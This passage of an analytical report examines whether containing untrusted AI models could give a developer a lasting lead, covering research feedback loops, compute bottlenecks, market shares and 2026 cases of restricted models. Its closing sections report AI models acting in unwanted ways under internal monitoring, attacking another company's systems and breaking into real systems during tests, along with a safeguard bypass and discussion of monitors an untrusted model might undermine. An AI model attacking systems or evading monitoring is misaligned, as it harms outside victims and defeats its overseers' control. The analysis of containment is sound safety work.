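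Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is among the newest, and it splits r in two. The simple version assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency, which determines how much AI labour the chips supply, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research if capability stalls, and a fixed AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks if efficiency stalls.

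Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by comparing how fast the computing power needed for a given result has fallen with how fast research staff has grown. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of their growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people, which gives returns of 3.45.

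Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs over the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are stronger evidence that efficiency is the likely limiting factor, since it has the lower returns in 80% of them. The efficiency data are poor, with estimates that differ tenfold between sources.

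### Whether computing power stops the loop

Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Critics of the intelligence explosion think these chips are the real limit, because new training methods have to be tested, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Whether the critics are right depends on how easily research labour can replace the computing power used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing computing power, and the loop can sustain itself. If σ is below 1, the loop dies out unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider such an easing unlikely, because even a constant human workforce would then be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

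The paper estimated σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It looked at how the ratio of research computing to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power. A second estimate allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the newest models, which makes each experiment more expensive every year. This estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

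The same data can support either side, depending on how large an experiment has to be. There are also only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments, because they would choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Another reply is that automation can advance fast enough to overcome the bottleneck. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from the rest of the economy, where better technology raises output and higher output funds more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within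 six years. The paper finds that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists explain that their low threshold for explosive growth, 13% task automation, depends on the condition that tasks only humans can do never hold back output. They believe such bottlenecks are important and would cause AI-driven growth to trail off without fast automation.

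Even with unlimited chips, research can absorb only so many workers at once, because some steps have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of engineers could double in ten minutes. Standard models ignore this limit. Their results still hold if the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the AI workforce grows. If the tools improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or the growth rate rises only once. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve.

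A developer that can safely use a million untrusted AI researchers gains little from them if it lacks the chips to test their ideas, and its lead then depends on who owns the most chips. With this bottleneck, the usefulness lost to containment also matters less, because losing 40% of the AI labour does little harm if that labour was waiting for chips anyway.

### What a feedback loop does to a lead

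Now suppose the loop does run, and two firms follow exactly the same path with the same containment, with A three months ahead of B. A always stays three months ahead, but its lead in capability can change enormously, depending on r. The next table assumes, again only for illustration, that A's first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| Returns r | Time for A's first ten doublings | A's software relative to B's at the start | The same after A's ten doublings |
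|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 123 months | 1.5 times as efficient | 1.1 times |
| 1.07 | 49 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 20 months | 1.3 times | 32 times |

At r = 2, a delay that had little effect at first leaves B with software about a thirtieth as good. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 the lead grows only slightly, and at 0.83 it shrinks. Step 3 of the argument, that the gain grows faster than rivals catch up, therefore holds only if r is well above 1 or the rival is slow to adopt containment.

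Progress also accelerates strongly in Gan's model. Full-speed development takes 18 months, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them. A rival three months behind on the same path is therefore only about halfway when the leader finishes.

Even with the loop, B could still overtake A by recklessly forgoing containment. If containment preserves 60% of the AI researchers' output, an uncontained firm needs only 60% as long for the same doublings. At r = 2, B could start three months behind, complete the ten doublings in about 14 months, and finish six months before A if nothing went wrong.

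A software loop is also hard for outsiders to share in. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power within one country or company. If the loop also ran through chip production and the rest of industry, many countries and firms would take part, which would spread power more widely. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to found competitors, which closes one of the leaks in step 2.

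Containment might also weaken the loop, because a developer would probably tighten the limits as its models became more capable. A constant loss of usefulness doesn't affect the threshold, since it slows every doubling by the same factor. At r = 1.07, acceleration stops if the models lose another 4.4% of their remaining usefulness with each doubling of efficiency. At r = 2, they would have to lose 29%.

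Rules that keep some research tasks for people, such as approving the training of a new model, would have a stronger effect. In Tadepalli's model, if people must always do a share h of the tasks, total research capacity can never exceed

(1/h)^(1/0.39)

times what the human staff could do alone, however many AI researchers the company runs. The 0.39 reflects how poorly one research task can stand in for another, and is itself an uncertain estimate. Reserving 20% of tasks for people would cap capacity at about 62 times the human level and rule out a lasting explosion. A rival that had shelved its models would still be hopelessly behind.

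## Market data on concentration and how long leads last

In the worked examples above, a developer's lead depended mostly on how quickly its rivals caught up, and that speed was an assumption. Market data from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the real speed, but they cover frontier AI in general because nobody reports separately on firms that contain untrusted models.

### Shares of business spending

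*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together received 88% of what businesses spent in 2025 on AI model APIs, the connections through which a company's own software calls a model. The estimate draws on a survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. They reported what share of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by scale and compared them with published accounts where it could. Businesses spent $12.5 billion on these APIs, about a third of the $37 billion of generative AI spending that Menlo counted. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which had the largest share.

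By September 2026 the same three companies had 95%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Anthropic had 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google only 9%, so the top two went from 67% to 86% in about a year. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a market with a single seller. Leaving out the small suppliers, the total rose from 2,770 to 4,067. That is roughly like going from 3.6 equal-sized sellers to 2.5. (Whether a firm with 55% has a monopoly in the legal sense is a separate question.)

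On a broader measure that also includes applications, frontier developers took 69% of what businesses spent on using AI, up from 50%. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that coding was the largest application, at $34 billion, and that two companies together received 70% of that spending.

Other surveys rank the companies differently. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform for building AI agents in August 2026, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A company can evidently spend most of its money on one developer's models and build its systems on another's platform, which should make it easier to change models.

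Some figures do suggest market power, however. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July 2026 even though its prices were higher. In Menlo's data, open-weight models did 19% of the work but earned only 4% of the money. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo figures, gives their average price as $0.13 per million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.70 for closed models. Most customers still paid about five times as much for closed models. But open models' share of the work was only 11% a year earlier, so they are taking some business from the leaders.

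### Computing power and the cost of a frontier model

The companies that use the most computing power often don't own it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from rivals. It is the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business (Parekh, *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, 2026), and it has an agreement with Google for up to a million of Google's own AI chips. According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the agreement was a serious mistake by Google, because it has no clause that would let Google take the chips back when its own researchers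 run short.

This division between owners and users matters for step 3 because an owner that also builds AI could refuse to renew its contract with a developer that was pulling ahead. The missing clause suggests that Google, at least, gave up that option for a while.

SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He forecasts that the world will add 30, 50 and then 70 gigawatts of capacity over three successive years, that the two firms will be taking half of the additions by the end of 2027, and that new chips will do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation. At three times the efficiency, half of the 70 gigawatts would match 105 gigawatts of older chips, more than the 80 gigawatts that all companies together would add in the previous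 two years. These figures show how quickly owning the newest chips can outweigh owning older ones, but the forecast assumes that the two firms can keep paying for new capacity.

A single training run costs much less than these sums suggest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Suppose, as a rough guide, that a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The run then takes

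10²⁶ / (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours

and costs about $170 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's quarterly computing bill. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training use so much of it. Menlo puts total spending on model development at about $100 billion a year.

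Secrecy therefore protects a lead better than the price of the final training run does. A rival that knows how to build a leading model could afford to train one fairly easily, but discovering the methods independently takes a research budget of billions.

### How far ahead the leader is

The most precise recent comparison comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives data on the company's models, including some it had not released. One measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to 机器之心's detailed Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3.

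To turn a lead in points into time, we need to know how fast scores rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong posts, uses a trend of 29 points a year. Among Anthropic's internal models alone, scores rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, which suggests about 42 points a year.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap at 29 points a year | Gap at 42 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
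| Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.0 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's internal model over Fable 5.2 | 6.9 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's internal model over GPT-6.2 Astra | 9.9 | 18 weeks | 12 weeks |

These gaps are probably biased in Anthropic's favor, because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Even so, the lead among released models is well under two months.

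The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap has at times been much smaller. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 ranked second of the 105 models the research group Epoch AI was tracking in January 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was competitive.

How often first place changes hands depends on the measure. In business spending, it has changed once. OpenAI had 50% of spending at the end of 2023, but Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, 32% to 25%, and Anthropic has led each of Menlo's estimates since. According to Menlo, Anthropic also led the coding leaderboards for 18 months from June 2024. On Anthropic's capability index, OpenAI's o3 was 8.5 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in spring 2025, and Fable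 5.2 was ahead in November 2026, so first place must have changed at least once between those dates.

Usage can give yet another picture of the market. In the first week of December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's AI company, was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. It accounted for about 12% of the platform's tokens that week, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

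Google is the clearest example of a lead that didn't last. In November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro led most major evaluations in Google's own comparison. By July 2026 SemiAnalysis ranked the company fifth, and Google's share of business API spending more than halved in about a year. Google lost ground despite having its own chips, a great deal of money and a famous research laboratory throughout.

### METR's calculation from OpenAI's pretraining record

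A lead of a few weeks could still grow if the leader were speeding up, and in November 2026 OpenAI published data that seemed to show a remarkable speed-up. The data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success by the loss, the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

over a set of text the model has not seen. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code.

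METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to this 13-model record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The calculation compares OpenAI only with its own past, so it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI is pulling away from other developers. A firm that is six months behind and starts working at twice the leader's speed catches up in six months. OpenAI was slightly behind on Anthropic's index in November 2026, so a burst of progress at OpenAI may well have narrowed the gap between the two companies.

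Another, fairly ordinary explanation for the burst, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's own numbers fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but treats this as doubtful. If OpenAI was catching up with where it should have been, the steep part of the curve won't last.

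A fall in loss is a poor guide to overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index after February 2026. It has since suggested an explanation, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

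Anthropic seems to have sped up as well. METR estimated that the company's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, counting its internal model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) explains that the two companies' losses are in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Both curves got steeper in 2026, whereas step 3 requires one firm to speed up while its rivals do not.

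### Models kept inside the company

The main limitation of all these data is that they mostly cover released models. Spending surveys cannot count models that nobody can buy, and may barely register those offered only to selected customers. Independent tests have the same limitation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR and found even those increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR could publish only a heavily redacted report when it studied progress inside Anthropic.

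Voluntary disclosures from late 2026 give a rough idea of how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic already had an internal model that scored 181.8 in September, while its best released model in early December was still Fable 5.2, at 179.4. The internal model was 9 to 12 weeks ahead. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model whose loss was 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate of 0.156 a year.

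So both companies seem to hold back models that are two or three months ahead of their public ones. If their internal leads are equal, the four to five weeks between their public models is a fair estimate of the gap between their internal models. If OpenAI's internal model had turned out no better than its public one, the internal gap would have been three or four months, and customers would have seen the same public models.

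Market data would probably not show a lead that comes from containment, since a developer is least likely to sell the untrusted models that most need containment. Public market shares could even stay level while the lead grew.

### Whether rivals can copy containment

Step 2 also requires the developer to keep its containment methods to itself for some time. Much of the general approach is already public. Chin and colleagues list published policies on loss of control from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Korean company NAVER. Meta's covers failures in its ability to understand and oversee its systems, and NAVER's requires reviews whenever a model's performance improves greatly. A rival can learn from these documents which risks to consider and which broad measures other companies take, but would need much more to build a working system.

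Outside evaluators carry knowledge between companies too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR assessed GPT-5 before its release, using AI to review the model's reasoning and having OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Evaluators owe each company confidentiality, but they would still learn which kinds of precautions work and could ask the next company why it lacks them.

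Firms can also buy some of the tools. In 2025 Tully and colleagues described a new group of suppliers, including LangChain, Braintrust and Judgment Labs, whose software records what AI systems do while they run. Customers want it mainly to find faults in ordinary products. A developer could adapt it to monitor an untrusted model, but would need much stronger guarantees that it would still work if the model tried to undermine it.

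Staff movement spreads know-how unevenly. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, moved from Google to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Neither is known mainly for work on containment, but their moves show that the most valuable researchers can change employers quickly. Each went to one of the two leaders. If containment specialists did the same, their departures would take knowledge away from the firms trying to catch up.

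Developers sometimes publish sensitive information for safety reasons even when it hurts them commercially. Pachocki acknowledged that his loss data gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's data twelve days later. One could reasonably expect developers to be similarly open about containment methods, though perhaps less so about incidents, which embarrass the company and can invite regulation.

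Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, and Kaplan expects these monitors to improve along with pretraining. A rival with weaker models might therefore get worse results even if it copied every procedure, because its monitors would be weaker too. But its untrusted models would also be less capable, and so presumably easier to contain.

Together, these findings suggest that a developer could fairly easily keep containment exclusive for months but would struggle to do so for years. In the earlier worked example, copying after three months was enough to stop the lead from growing. However, the evidence on copying is indirect, and nobody has measured how long a second developer takes to reproduce a containment system.

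### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Even if everybody knows how to contain a model, only large firms may be able to afford it. Some of the costs are fixed. A developer needs specialists who design the limits and investigate alarms, as well as secure systems that the model cannot change, whether it runs one project or a thousand. The computing power for monitoring, on the other hand, grows with the amount of work there is to monitor. If F is the yearly fixed cost, S is what the firm spends on computing and v is the extra computing that monitoring takes for each dollar of S, containment adds

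F/S + v

to each dollar.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $200 million a year and the variable cost v is 5% of spending. Both figures are invented, but Anthropic's recent spending is almost $40 billion a year. Containment would cost a firm of that size 0.5% + 5% = 5.5% of its spending, compared with 20% + 5% = 25% for a firm that spends $1 billion. If a contained model adds 15% to the value of a firm's computing, containment pays only when F/S is below 10%, so the firm must spend more than $2 billion a year. The small firm would sensibly shelve its untrusted model while the large firm used its own, even though both had the same knowledge.

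Shared suppliers would reduce this advantage. If ten developers split the same $200 million through an outside company, the threshold would fall to $200 million of spending a year. A stricter security standard would raise it again. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals if an investment bust hit the industry. They would then acquire the rivals' safety teams as well.

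Some safety measures delay work, which hurts a large firm at least as much as a small one. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it worked on security and alignment. Six weeks is slightly longer than Anthropic's measured lead over OpenAI's best released model. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress because its other research can continue, but its lead is short enough for such delays to matter.

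### Four ways the market could develop

The data so far do not show what kind of market AI will become. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable AI models will be and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz wrote them to guide European policy and does not discuss containment, but each scenario has implications for step 3.

In two of the scenarios, models become interchangeable. In "Generic AI", costs are also low, so many companies catch up and models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. Containment might still give a developer an advantage for several months, but step 3 would fail because its rivals would soon have equally useful models. In "Brent Crude AI", only a few very rich companies can produce models, as with oil. No single developer would pull ahead of the others, but the group could pull ahead of everyone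 else, and the fixed costs of containment would help keep newcomers out.

Step 3 is most likely to hold in the "Big AI" scenario, where models stay different from each other and each generation needs more computing power, private data and money than the last. A developer that got more research out of an untrusted model could use the results to build the next model, attract more customers and pay for more computing power. Gahntz notes that only this scenario would justify the very high valuations of frontier AI companies, so investors are in effect betting on it.

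In "Specialized Frontiers", general models are largely interchangeable, but companies keep lasting advantages in fields where they have private data and close ties to the industry. A lead in medicine or engineering would give a developer power in that field but little elsewhere. AI research could be an exception, because a company with the best private data on how to improve AI models, including years of records from contained models, could turn its specialised lead into a general one.

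The spending shares of 2026 look most like Big AI, while the falling price of open models and the modest cost of a training run point towards the cheaper scenarios. Nicolas argues that interchangeable models would not prevent concentration. He notes that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, but customers keep moving to the newest level, and a laboratory can profit by repeatedly reaching it first. The short gaps between released models fit this argument, because a company that is always a few weeks ahead could win most customers without its lead ever growing, and so gain market power even though step 3 had failed.

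Gahntz also expects owners of computing power and chipmakers to do well in every scenario, so a developer could beat its rivals on models and still depend on its suppliers. But the four scenarios are about models that customers can buy. In any of them, a developer that used a contained model only for its own research could build a lead until it ran short of chips or a rival learned to do the same.

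## Restricted models and internal use in 2026

Several times in 2026, a developer or the US government kept a powerful AI model away from most customers. These episodes are evidence of how long a developer can keep a strong model to itself and who can intervene. Most of them involved misuse restrictions, which limit a model because of what its users might do, whereas containment deals with what the model itself might do.

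A misuse restriction makes the model less useful to customers but leaves the developer's own staff free to use it as they like, whereas containment makes it less useful to the developer. The cases are therefore only indirect evidence about containment, and misuse restrictions probably help a developer's lead more than containment would.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model and did not plan to make it generally available.

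Instead, Anthropic gave access to a chosen group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The group included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models, were also partners, so some of Anthropic's rivals could see the model's strengths first-hand. They could use it only for defensive security work.

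On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

One rival needed much less time. On 26 June, 80 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described its new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. This was OpenAI's own comparison on a single benchmark. The real lead was also somewhat longer than 80 days, because Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for some weeks before April. Still, the result suggests that Anthropic overestimated how far behind its closest rival was, although one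 company's success doesn't refute a forecast about many companies.

Anthropic had itself ended part of the exclusivity by then. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, to ordinary customers. Approved partners received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

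On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order directed federal agencies to set up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). It also created a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. It explicitly did not create mandatory licensing, and the legal publication Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have done so without an existing or new statute.

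Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

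The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything the researchers had demonstrated. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that government testers later agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

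According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

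Meanwhile, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5, and Anthropic still had Claude Opus 4.8. The withdrawal seems to have done Anthropic little lasting commercial harm, since the company had the largest share of business spending in September.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic was to blame for the directive because it had described its product as a munition.

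As Anthropic described it, the directive did not apply to its American employees. They could lawfully have kept using the models for research while customers had no access.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

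About 20 companies received access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on who chose them. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. But Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". If so, federal officials were deciding which companies could use the country's best model.

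OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but argued that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. A developer considering refusal would have had in mind what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

The restriction lasted 13 days. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the Commerce Department approved the launch after its testing centre ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms. For the last eight days of the restriction, Fable 5 was back on sale while most customers still couldn't buy GPT-5.6. The most powerful configuration of GPT-5.6 scored 91.9% on a coding benchmark, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, but OpenAI could make only limited commercial use of the better score until the government agreed to the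 launch.

Think tanks from different political camps reached similar conclusions about the new system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it pre-approval in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The Center's paper adds that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it.

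### One model under two names

In November Anthropic released its next flagship as Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for organisations it has approved, mainly in cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This standing procedure replaces a hand-picked group of partners, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

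For most work, approved organisations had no head start, because everyone else could use Fable 5.2. The safeguards also made it only slightly less useful to ordinary customers outside the sensitive fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. This is one of the few published measurements of how much a safety measure reduces performance. It doesn't measure how much containment would reduce usefulness, though, since a filter for a narrow set of dangerous requests interferes much less than limits on everything a model does.

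OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists it at 61% on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each company's models faced different tasks, so the scores don't show which company is ahead. Comparing Anthropic's own models is more useful. With its safeguards switched off, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the earlier Mythos 5.1 on all three cybersecurity and biology tests for which Anthropic lists both. A model that Anthropic sells widely thus had abilities that the company had previously reserved for a few approved organisations, and only the safeguards kept customers from using them.

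### Models restricted because of their own behaviour

In at least one clear public case, a developer has restricted a model because of the model's behavior. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed.

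OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. It also began monitoring whole runs of work instead of only single actions. Then it restored limited access, still under monitoring.

This case is close to step 1 of the five-step argument, that containment lets a developer use a model it would otherwise shelve. OpenAI had a very capable model that it didn't fully trust, and better monitoring helped it resume using the model. But OpenAI also improved the model's alignment, so containment wasn't the only reason it could do so. Unwanted behaviour also doesn't require hidden aims, since a model that is too persistent may do things nobody asked for.

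In a second case, in August, OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). By then, OpenAI's models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a rating at which its own policy required a pause. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the attack and denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

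OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring during the pause. METR reported in October that outside reviewers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

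After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. These disclosures are some evidence against Kulveit's fear that companies would keep early incidents private. But the attacks had outside victims, who might have gone public themselves. If containment had stopped the models in time, there would have been no victims, and the public would have learned of the attempts only if the developers disclosed them.

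### AI research inside the developers

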